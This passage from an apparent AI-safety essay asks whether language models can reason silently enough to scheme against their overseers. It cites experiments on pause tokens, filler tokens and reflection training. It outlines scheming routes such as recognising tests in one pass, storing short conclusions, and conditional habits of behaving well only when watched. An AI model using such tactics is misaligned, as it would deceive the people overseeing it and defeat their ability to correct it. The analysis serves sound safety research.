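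Frontier models can't be limited in quite this way, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers easy two-hop questions almost perfectly without special practice. Both studies used models with under a billion parameters and artificial text. Karmim and colleagues say it is an open question whether long natural documents, in which related facts often appear together, can replace deliberate practice. They also cite earlier work in which models could combine facts given in the prompt but not facts from memory. A model plotting against its overseer would have much of the information it needs in the conversation or files it was given. The data requirements are therefore weaker evidence against scheming than they first appear, though they suggest that long chains of silent reasoning about unfamiliar material won't develop from a small amount of accidental practice.

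Small models seem to need training even to use empty positions. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added a "pause" token to the vocabulary of a model with a billion parameters. During pretraining, they inserted pauses at random places, making up about 10% of each sequence, and ignored the model's predictions there. They then fine-tuned the model on nine tasks, with a row of pauses before each answer, and compared it with a model trained without pauses.

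With pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the model did better on eight of the nine tasks, although the pauses had replaced about a tenth of its pretraining text. It gained 18 points on the SQuAD reading questions and 8 points on a test of common sense, but on GSM8K it improved only from 7.5% to 8.5%. With pauses only in fine-tuning, it improved by smaller amounts on about five tasks and did worse on GSM8K. Goyal and colleagues also tried pauses only in pretraining, with none before the answers, and found clear gains on just two tasks. So most of the benefit required both pretraining with pauses and pauses before the answer.

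As with filler tokens, the model had no other task to perform during a pause, and the extra reasoning helped produce the answer to the visible task.

### Abilities that nobody trained for

These results would be fairly strong evidence against hidden reasoning, except that models can apparently develop abilities no one trained them for. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 use filler tokens without any known training for it. Something in large-scale training, or in the size of the models, replaced the special training examples that Pfau and colleagues' tiny model needed.

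General skills might transfer to a hidden line of reasoning in a similar way. A model that learns to predict what a user will object to, or what a program will do three steps later, could use the same skills to predict an overseer. Carlsmith mentions that a schemer could work out its strategy again whenever necessary, as part of its normal reasoning about how to reach goals. If skills transferred like this, training wouldn't need to reward deception specifically, but the model would still need a way to keep the two tasks apart.

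An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that training can also change silent content without rewarding it directly. The researchers call the method counterfactual reflection training. They collected transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 working on 10,000 tasks, cut each off at a random point, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection using principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the transcript and the question alone. They didn't train it on how to continue the task.

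They then tested the model in situations where nobody asked it to reflect. In one test, the model reported on a session in which an agent had failed to find a bug and planted one instead. In the other, its instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Another language model scored the replies from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (fully deceptive). To see whether the new silent content was responsible, the researchers also removed the J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training.

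| Test | Original model | After training | Original, vectors removed | After training, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the planted bug, removing the vectors narrowed the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03. On the deceptive roles, the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, because the original model also became more deceptive. Most of the improvement on those roles must have come from something other than the vectors, such as content outside the researchers' word list.

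The experiment weakens the argument that hidden content needs its own reward. Training on what the model would write if someone asked was enough to put words such as "ethical" and "honestly" into its activations when nobody asked, and to change its behaviour. Text about deception might have a similar effect. The model that represented "fake" and "secretly" after reading documents about cheating, described in the previous section on activations, seems to be an example. But the implanted concepts were related to what the model was already doing, so the result is better evidence that training could give a model an unspoken attitude to its task than that it could produce a separate chain of reasoning about another subject.

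### Scheming without a second line

A model might also scheme without doing two things at once, by reasoning about its situation only rarely, when the visible task needs little computation, and storing a short conclusion. On the earlier estimate, one forward pass might be enough to recognize a test and choose to behave carefully. The model could then use all of the following thousands of passes for its visible task.

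A model that reasons in writing could work out longer plans there, with all the serial depth it needs, but overseers could read what it wrote. Carlsmith lists making models plan in readable notes among the ways to make scheming more difficult, along with time pressure and traps that are harder to tell from real opportunities. If a model can't do long planning silently, it would have to do that planning in the notes.

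Finally, a model could act on a learned habit. Carlsmith notes that once a schemer has stored the conclusion that it should do well in training, training might fix that conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it, which would leave a model that behaves well without scheming. A conditional habit, like the one Montoya and colleagues trained into their coding models, is more worrying. Ordinary training could produce one whenever it rewards different behaviour in recognizably test-like situations than in others. The speed argument has little force against such a habit, which takes hardly any computation. The data requirements are also a weak objection, since the habit repeats the same few steps every time.
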